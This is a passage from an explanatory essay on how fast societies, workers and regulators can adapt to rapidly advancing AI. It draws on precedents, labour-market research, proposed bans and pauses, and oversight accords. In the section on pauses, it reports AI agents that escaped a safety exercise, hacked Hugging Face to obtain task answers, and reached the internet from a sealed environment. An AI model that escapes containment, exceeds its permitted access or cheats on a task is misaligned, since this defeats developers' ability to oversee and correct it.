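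A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits once it expected to sell substitutes. To allow faster changes, the negotiators also let members tighten limits on gases already covered if two-thirds voted for it, without each country having to ratify the change. Members used this procedure repeatedly in the 1990s as evidence of ozone damage grew worse. Collingridge's dilemma was weaker here than it might have been, because CFCs could be replaced without giving up refrigeration.

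The 28 months don't include the 11 years between the chemists' warning and the discovery of the hole, when a few countries banned CFCs in spray cans and producers disputed the evidence.

Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a **Covid vaccine** on 2 December. The fastest previous vaccine had taken about four years. The US regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine three weeks after receiving the application, using emergency powers that Congress had created in 2004.

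Regulators still required the large final trial, which enrolled more than 40,000 people, but they saved time by reviewing data as it arrived. Companies ran stages in parallel instead of waiting for each result. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the COVID-19 vaccines worked, so factories could start early. The trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus. Researchers had already spent years working on related coronaviruses and on the messenger RNA method that two of the first vaccines used.

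All three responses look slower if measured from the first warning or the underlying research, but they were fast once people agreed on the problem and had a remedy they could verify. In most areas of AI, governments disagree about which harms matter most and have no remedy comparable to replacing CFCs or correcting two-digit dates. Narrow harms are easier to address. The EU's ban on AI tools that create sexual images without consent took effect about a year after the Commission proposed the law that eventually included it.

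### arXiv's limit on papers

A single organisation that controls access can respond faster than a legislature. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest site where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The time monthly submissions took to double fell from 7.6 years to 2.1. Boboris attributes the growth partly to AI tools, which have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can write.

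arXiv had already tried several narrower measures. It restricted each author to three papers under review at a time in 2024, and later tightened its rules on computer science review articles, as The Decoder reports. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for authors who leave unchecked AI text in their papers, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes (Maruccia (2026) gives the details). On 1 October it went further and limited everyone to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators have to read those too.

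Submissions to arXiv rose anyway, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, and growth of about 3% a month is enough to double submissions every two years, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet. But one month is very little evidence, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

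The limit will probably have a modest effect. It applies only to the person who uploads a paper, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. It also can't stop growth that comes from more people each sending one or two papers. It should work best on the small group who, according to arXiv adviser Thomas Dietterich (reported in The Insider, 2026), send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

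SocArXiv, a smaller site for social science, took the blunter step of refusing most papers about AI from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that it wrote a policy during the pause, which lasted about three months, and published it in March. The pause reduced the moderators' work, but it also turned away good papers as well as bad ones.

arXiv calls its own limit a stopgap, meant to give it time to improve its moderation tools and decide what to expect of authors who use AI. The number of papers is therefore not the best measure of whether it works. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers, and a fall in that number would be better evidence that the limit had helped.

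## How well do individuals adapt?

People adapt one at a time, even when a new rule applies to everyone from a set date. There is good evidence on whether people anticipate fast growth and on what happens to workers who lose their jobs. The evidence is much weaker for Toffler's idea that rapid change in itself overwhelms people.

### Underestimating growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974, and asked them to estimate its value in 1979. The index was growing about 2.7-fold a year, so the correct answer was about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half of that, and two-thirds less than a tenth. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

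Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) explain in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people behave as if growth continues at a constant rate that is far too low, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. On this model, they would expect the pollution index to grow about 1.2-fold a year and reach only about 400 by 1979. Showing them more data points didn't improve their extrapolations.

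Some of these low answers may have been sensible, because real trends often level off and a person might doubt that pollution could grow 150-fold in five years. But people also give low answers when the question states the growth rate and leaves only the arithmetic. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group saw the growth of an epidemic as a daily percentage and another saw it as a doubling time. The correct answers correspond to 974 cases growing for 30 days:

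| Question | Growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, slow growth | 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases, slow growth | Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases, fast growth | 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases, fast growth | Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | From 26% to 9% a day | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
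| Cases avoided by slowing growth | From 3 to 8 days | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |

Doubling times reduced the bias, but it was still large for fast growth, so it should matter far more for some technologies than for others. At 2% a year, a quantity grows 1.22-fold in ten years, and someone who imagines a straight line would expect 1.20-fold. At the 41% annual rate for computer chips, it grows 31-fold, and the same person would expect only 5.1-fold.

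The bias seems to cost people money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used surveys that asked Americans what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%. The true yearly rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes less after every payment. Households with more bias borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other differences. They also gained more from financial advice, so outside help can make up for some of the error.

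### Can people learn to see it?

Early attempts to train people not to underestimate exponential growth mostly failed, but experiments during the pandemic had more success. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of Covid cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

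In a second experiment, a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days made the guesses more accurate. In a third, all participants learned the doubling time and forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. Those who worked through the forecast in three-day steps gave final answers 2.7 times as high as those who guessed straight away. In both experiments, the people who got help were also more willing to support social distancing.

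Lammers and colleagues suspect that their instructions worked because the virus was frightening and constantly in the news. They measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. *Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic* (Tranter and Vittert, 2020) reports surveys in Chile, China, Italy and the United States, in which people who understood exponential growth better were no more likely to keep their distance from others.

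Tools help with part of the problem of judging exponential growth. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, note that a calculator can fix arithmetic errors but not a misunderstanding of what to calculate. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people badly underestimated an epidemic's growth when they saw it on an ordinary graph, but some forecasts came close to the target on a logarithmic graph, where exponential growth looks like a straight line.

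This evidence supports the claim that fast technologies surprise people, but it doesn't show that people can't adjust. The experiments measure quick forecasts, whereas people adapt over months or years and can see what is happening as they do. People could learn to use smartphones without having predicted their spread. The bias does the most damage when people must commit early, as students do when they choose a four-year degree.

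### Losing a job

The best evidence on how workers adjust comes from following their earnings for years after a layoff. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied people in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s after at least six years with the same employer. They compared these workers with similar ones who stayed employed, so the losses include pay rises the displaced workers missed. Workers from struggling firms were still earning about 25% less several years later.

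Later research confirmed that the losses last, and showed how much they depend on circumstances. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, 2011) added up the lost earnings of American men over 20 years. A man who lost his job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Antoine Bertheau and colleagues, 2023) found losses about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer southern Europeans found new work. So a large part of the loss can't be explained by a fixed limit on how well people adapt.

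Adjustment is harder when a whole region loses its main employers. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American areas whose factories competed with Chinese imports, in a series of papers beginning with *The China Syndrome* (2013). The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, yet *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that employment rates and incomes in the most exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. Other work had replaced only about 14 of every 100 factory jobs lost, relative to population. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and younger adults.

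*Places versus People* (2025) later followed individual workers. Total employment in the exposed areas had more than recovered, but mostly because young people and immigrants took new jobs in services such as health care and education. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs, and workers who had been there from the start did not fully recover their lost earnings. Employment in an area can therefore recover even though many of the people who lived through the shock have not adapted.

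Neither kind of study measures the effect of AI. Office jobs are spread more widely than jobs in furniture or textile factories were, and are often in cities with many other employers, so people who lose them should find new work more easily. But if AI reduced demand for many office occupations at once, workers would have fewer similar jobs to move into.

### What retraining achieves

Retraining has had mixed results in trials. TRT Haber's *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı* reports a Brookings Institution analysis that found no statistically significant gain in employment or earnings from 60 years of federal training programmes in the United States. That conclusion is a little too harsh, because a large randomised trial of the main federal programme in the late 1980s found modest earnings gains for adults, though none for young people.

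A newer trial, reported by Kenneth Fortson and colleagues in 2017, randomly assigned more than 30,000 job seekers at 28 sites to different levels of help. One-to-one help from employment staff raised earnings, but adding money for training brought no clear further gain within 30 months. Many people who weren't offered the money found training elsewhere, which makes the comparison less informative.

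The best results come from "sectoral" programmes, which train people for jobs that local employers are trying to fill, for example in IT or health care. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviews randomised trials in which participants' earnings rose by amounts ranging from just over a tenth to at least a third, mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations. These programmes are hard to expand because they screen applicants carefully and depend on close links with employers. They also mostly serve low-wage workers, many of them young, so the results may not apply to, for example, a 50-year-old accountant.

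There is less evidence on experienced workers. In a 2018 study, Benjamin Hyman examined federal aid for Americans who lost jobs to imports. He relied on the fact that approval was partly a matter of luck, because some officials approved applications more readily than others. Workers who got aid, including training, earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Retraining seems to have softened the loss without permanently raising their earnings.

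Demand for retraining could grow a lot. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a projection by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate, so even a capable worker may have to spend months qualifying.

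A new American nonprofit, RAISE US, aims to outperform the federal programmes. According to TRT Haber, it has more than $500 million of a planned $1 billion, with support from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. It is running pilots in four states and will judge them by whether people get and keep jobs, not by enrolment. That is the right measure, but without a comparison group RAISE US won't know how many participants would have found work anyway.

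### The missing white-collar jobs

RAISE US also co-wrote the best-known estimate of AI's possible effect on employment, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), with the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the estimate's finding that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. That path leads to about 33.4 million jobs today, and the actual number is about 31.9 million, or 4.5% fewer.

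White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so missing jobs are ones employers would have added if the old trend had continued. That trend might have weakened even without AI, because the US workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed. A general shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

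The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports both, since the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, and only about 5% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in early 2024. AI is therefore unlikely to have started the decline, though it could have prolonged it.

The evidence on entry-level work points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports an update from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University on workers aged 22–25. These workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared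 with 13% lower a year earlier.

That 19% is a relative figure, so it also grows when less exposed occupations do well, as some have lately. Black Enterprise's *Workers Without College Degrees Are Thriving In A Tough Job Market* (2026) describes a Burning Glass analysis which found that unemployment among people aged 22–34 without degrees has rarely been lower in two decades, partly because construction, manufacturing and restaurants are short of workers. But employment has also fallen in absolute terms among young people in exposed jobs. The Stanford group's 2025 paper found that employment of software developers aged 22–25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. The update could not establish whether AI was the cause.

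More graduates are also competing for professional jobs. Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, says the number of people with bachelor's degrees is growing fast while the number without them is shrinking, and he doubts the change is temporary (Infobae, *El mercado laboral de Estados Unidos invierte la ecuación*, 2026). Graduates still do better overall. Among people aged 25–54, their unemployment averaged 2.7% in the year to July, compared with 4.7% for those with only a high school diploma.

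The latest job figures are inconclusive. Professional and business services added about 70,000 jobs in October, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026), and *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) found that vacancies rose that month in fields vulnerable to AI. But *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Falling unemployment is hard to reconcile with mass displacement, but it could be consistent with a slowdown in hiring if the workforce is shrinking.

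### How young workers are coping

Many graduates are adapting by settling for less than they wanted. Higher Ed Dive's *Recent grads are settling for jobs they plan to leave, research shows* describes a ZipRecruiter survey of 1,500 recent graduates, in which 77% got a job within three months, up from 63% a year earlier. But 18% had deliberately applied for a job below their level, and about half regarded their current job as a stepping stone. If the survey is representative, the job market is weaker than the time graduates take to find a first job suggests.

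Starting a career in a poor job market usually does less lasting damage than losing an established career. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a recession started on about 10% less pay, and that the gap closed within roughly ten years as they moved to better employers. That recovery came after the recessions ended, and if AI permanently removes junior jobs, graduates may no longer be able to make those moves.

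People without degrees could have more trouble if they work in offices. The Independent Singapore's *AI is putting key entry-level jobs at risk for workers without degrees* reports an estimate by Brookings and the nonprofit Opportunity@Work that 15 million workers without degrees are in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 11 million of them are in "gateway" jobs, such as customer service, which have traditionally led to better-paid work. Strong demand for builders and cooks does little to help a clerk with no training in either trade.

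### Does change itself make people ill?

Toffler's claim about rapid change is hard to test directly, because researchers can't assign fast technological change to one country and slow change to another. Psychologists have tested a narrower version. In the 1960s, psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe scored life events by how much readjustment they required, with 100 points for the death of a spouse, 73 for divorce and 50 for marriage. If change itself is harmful, both happy and sad events should make people ill.

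Toffler cited a study of US Navy crews in which men with higher life-change scores went on to have more illness at sea. The correlation was only about 0.12, so the scores explained between 1% and 2% of the variation in illness. Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer (1975) separated desirable events from undesirable ones and found that only undesirable events were correlated with distress. This counts against Toffler, because it suggests that people suffer from bad changes but can take a good deal of welcome change without harm.

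Job loss is clearly one of the changes that harm people. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found in *Job Displacement and Mortality* that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10–15% higher 20 years later. A technology that puts people out of work could therefore seriously harm their health, even if its novelty doesn't bother them.

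Long-running surveys show no steady decline in well-being of the kind Toffler expected. About 30% of Americans told the General Social Survey that they were "very happy" in 1972, and about 30% said so in 2018, after the arrival of personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The share fell sharply during the pandemic. A national figure can hide large declines in some groups, and too much else changed to isolate the effect of technology.

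Particular products can still make people slightly unhappier. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to stop using Facebook for four weeks, which improved the participants' well-being by a small amount, 0.09 standard deviations. The experiment measured the effect of using Facebook, not the effect of how quickly it spread.

Evidence on AI and stress is mostly opinion so far. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users of its Claude models and found that the heaviest users were the most optimistic about their careers, according to TRT Haber. The survey left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and stopped using it, so it can't show that heavy use makes people feel secure.

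In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. People can want slower development because they worry about jobs or safety, without feeling overwhelmed. About half of American employees already use AI at work, so many of the people who want it to slow down probably use it.

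## Is it better to slow the technology or to adapt faster?

People who think AI is developing too fast can ask for slower technology, faster adaptation or both. The choice would be most urgent if AI also sped up the rest of science, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects. He predicts that AI will make 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5–10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century" (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024).

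### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a thought experiment to show what such a speed-up would involve. They compress everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years after 1925:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1925 | An aircraft crosses the Pacific without stopping |
| Mid-1926 | Scientists discover nuclear fission |
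| October 1926 | The Manhattan Project begins, and an atomic bomb destroys Hiroshima three months later |
| Late 1928 | The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer a Soviet ultimatum |
| Mid-1929 | People walk on the Moon |

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technology arriving within a decade while people still think and negotiate at their normal speed. If people also sped up tenfold, the same history would just take less time. Instead, it is as if the technology took its full century but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse then apply the same compression to the next century, so that everything people might have invented by 2125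 arrives within a decade.

The thought experiment shows why a tenfold speed-up would be hard to manage, but not that one will happen. To assess whether one will, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare growth in human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated that AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability became ten times cheaper each year and the computing power for running models grew 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people, total effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

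Progress would grow more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in effort, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years, which is 1,000 times the increase required.

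The margin is less reassuring than it looks because the allowance for experiments is a guess. By Amdahl's law, research could become ten times faster only if the steps that AI can't speed up take at most a tenth of the original time.

### Can AI get round the slow steps?

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, seven of them in clinical trials. If AI eliminated the other five years, developing each drug would be only 1.7 times as fast. AI could still put many more drugs into trials at once, so the number approved each year might rise tenfold after a seven-year wait, provided there were enough patients and staff. To fit a century of medical progress into a decade, AI would have to make nearly all the discoveries in the first three years, or someone would have to shorten the trials.

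MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computing and simulation could advance enormously even if medicine stood still. They also expect AI to design much more informative experiments, and robots to eventually run them. If they are right, progress would be very uneven, and people might face disruption from software years before they got new cures.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10–100 times as fast as a person. In medical research, even this AI would have to wait for cells to grow, collect missing data and work within people's laws and habits. But Amodei thinks it would gradually get around many of these limits, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments or helping to improve the clinical trial system.

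Amodei's main evidence is that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, arguably drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, and some came surprisingly late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The example is suggestive, but hindsight makes a missed idea look easier to find than it was, and nobody counts the neglected ideas that would have led nowhere.

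Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, as "AI as Normal Technology" argued. They accuse many AI executives of assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would remove every obstacle, and cite Amodei's essay as an example. That is a little unfair, because Amodei lists most of the same obstacles. They disagree with him mainly about how long those obstacles would last.

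Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. They think the slowness of clinical trials should start a discussion about whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could redesign approval. In November 2026 they founded a nonprofit, STABL, to work on questions like these.

Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced when set to do open-ended research. This is some evidence that MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed decade hasn't started, because it begins only when AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires.

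### What delay costs

Slowing a technology can also lead to deaths, although the people who die for lack of it are harder to identify. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that people will die if AI is slowed at all, because AI could prevent many common causes of death. Amodei warns about AI's risks more than most executives, but he thinks the bureaucracy around clinical trials adds unnecessary delay. He also thinks regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight.

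Drug approval provides some of the best evidence on this trade-off. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug makers fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals saved 140,000–310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 years. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. Together these results favour hiring more reviewers over telling the existing ones to hurry.

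Self-driving cars are a harder case. Kapoor and colleagues cite opposition to them as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of safety. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human drivers. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. If deaths fell by the same percentage, replacing every human driver would save about 34,000 lives a year.

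That is an upper limit on what looser rules could achieve. Waymo's cars had driven too few miles for a reliable estimate of deaths, and most drivers couldn't buy such a car even if every state allowed it. Removing a legal barrier saves lives only when that barrier is keeping a safer product off the road.

### Bans and pauses

The strictest proposal in Washington would permanently ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, and it had not become law by early December. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also:

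- pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models;
- create a cabinet-level agency to monitor advanced AI, remove dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence;
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, or with a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

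The sponsors' best argument for the bill to ban artificial superintelligence is that it would write into law promises that AI companies have already made. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards.

One problem is its definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably meet that standard for many kinds of written work. A ban meant for machines nobody can control could therefore also cover products that a large share of American workers already use.

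OpenAI has since tried a short, voluntary pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand of the company's agents escaped from a safety exercise in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find the answers to their task. In August OpenAI halted one kind of training for two weeks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company then restarted smaller runs but kept its largest planned one on hold.

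In September another research model got onto the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains. It resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its safety teams also had AI agents search for gaps, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had an outside connection.

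OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, which is a tenth of one doubling if AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no end date, so it could last far longer. If the new regulator took 39 months to write its rules, as long as the EU took to pass the AI Act, a complete halt would hold back almost 11 doublings. OpenAI's experience suggests that even a very short pause can be worthwhile if the developer has a specific fault to fix, but it provides no evidence about a pause of several years with a much vaguer goal.

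A long pause also has to end somehow. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the opposite approach, starting rapid progress earlier so that it stretches over more years and is less extreme at its fastest. Developers would make some of the available software improvements beforehand, leaving less room for a sudden jump. This only helps if earlier progress makes later progress slower, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI may speed up its own improvement.

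### Making rules easier to change

Governments can also speed up adaptation by making rules easier to test, revise or trigger. Four methods have attracted the most interest, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Regulatory trials**, often called sandboxes, let firms test a product under lighter rules while a regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator has run one since 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2020) found that firms that entered it then raised about 15% more capital than comparable firms that hadn't. Investors evidently valued the scheme, but the study didn't measure whether customers were harmed.

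**Expiry dates** force lawmakers to vote on a law again. Congress has to renew the drug agency's fees every five years and has adjusted the terms each time. But a compulsory vote doesn't guarantee a careful review. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress did use the 2015 deadline for one of the other two to end the bulk collection of phone records, but by then lawmakers also had new information, because Edward Snowden had made the programme public.

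**Capability triggers** apply a rule once a model can do something dangerous. Current laws in California and the EU instead rely heavily on the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure. Those thresholds become outdated quickly, because MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match a regulated model two years later with a ninth of the computing power and stay below the threshold.

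A capability trigger avoids that problem, but someone has to decide when a model has reached it, and the trigger is weak if the company that would have to stop can also rewrite it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed the point at which it had promised to "halt further development". In August OpenAI paused some work and began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

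OpenAI itself now calls for mandatory national rules based on what AI systems can do, but critics doubt how much it wants them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), points to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

**AI inside government** could help officials keep up, but the first results are modest. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to let officials in sensitive jobs use the strongest models, which many could not easily do in 2025. Better tools should speed up drafting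 and analysis, but they would do less for rules that are late because lawmakers disagree.

### Will harm arrive before the defences?

The bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits may slow its harms much less. A hospital needs evidence, training and approval before it relies on a new model, whereas a criminal can start using one the day it is released. So even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about how slowly AI will change the economy, society might have little time to prepare for misuse.

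They propose resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on models being perfectly aligned (reliably doing what people intend) or on keeping AI in a few hands. "AI as Normal Technology" had already proposed incident reporting, early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and support for defenders who adopt AI. Most of these would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

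Resilience works best against harm that a society can recover from. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. Stronger defences might help prevent that, but nobody would be left to recover if they failed. This explains much of the disagreement over pausing, because only people who mainly fear recoverable harms, such as fraud, hacking and job losses, can accept some harm while defences catch up.

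MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some decisions can't wait for better AI. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the stronger AI that might have stopped them. Treaties take years to negotiate. Leaders serve terms of several years, so those in office when AI becomes very powerful may have been chosen well before anyone expected it.

So far the record is mixed. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to Sanders's office, while software can act in seconds. But the agents that later searched OpenAI's systems show that the skills needed to break in can also be used to find holes before an attacker does. The balance between attackers and defenders depends on how fast people can repair the holes AI finds.

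### Can one country slow down alone?

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause (Fortune, 2026). Their stated reason was that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

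Companies could in theory agree among themselves to pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should hear about it and pause similar work too. They also warn that such an agreement might break competition law. In August, Anthropic carried on after OpenAI paused, saying that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that had made OpenAI pause.

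A national law would solve the problem between American companies by slowing them all equally, but it would not bind their Chinese rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Axios in September that "We can't pause" because China won't. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would support slowing down if other countries did the same, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

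How long a country can safely slow down alone depends on its lead. With a six-month lead, it could stop for six months before a rival working at the same pace caught up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leading power could build up a lead and use it to slow down during the most dangerous period. They also propose that the United States and China agree in advance to share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything might well prefer a guaranteed 20% share, but only while neither side knows who will win.

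Any agreement would need inspections. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they cover a lot of ground and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could therefore find many of the chips, but finding out what the chips are doing is much harder.

For now, the US government has chosen voluntary oversight. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

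It did produce results quickly. Seven weeks later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. They will get access to unreleased models, training data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give assessors the same access as employees. OpenAI can also ask the assessors to remove confidential evidence from their reports.

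### What would change people's minds

Each of these positions makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

| Position | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will compress a century into a decade | AI matches leading scientists at open-ended research, but several years later new drugs and materials still reach users at about the old rate |
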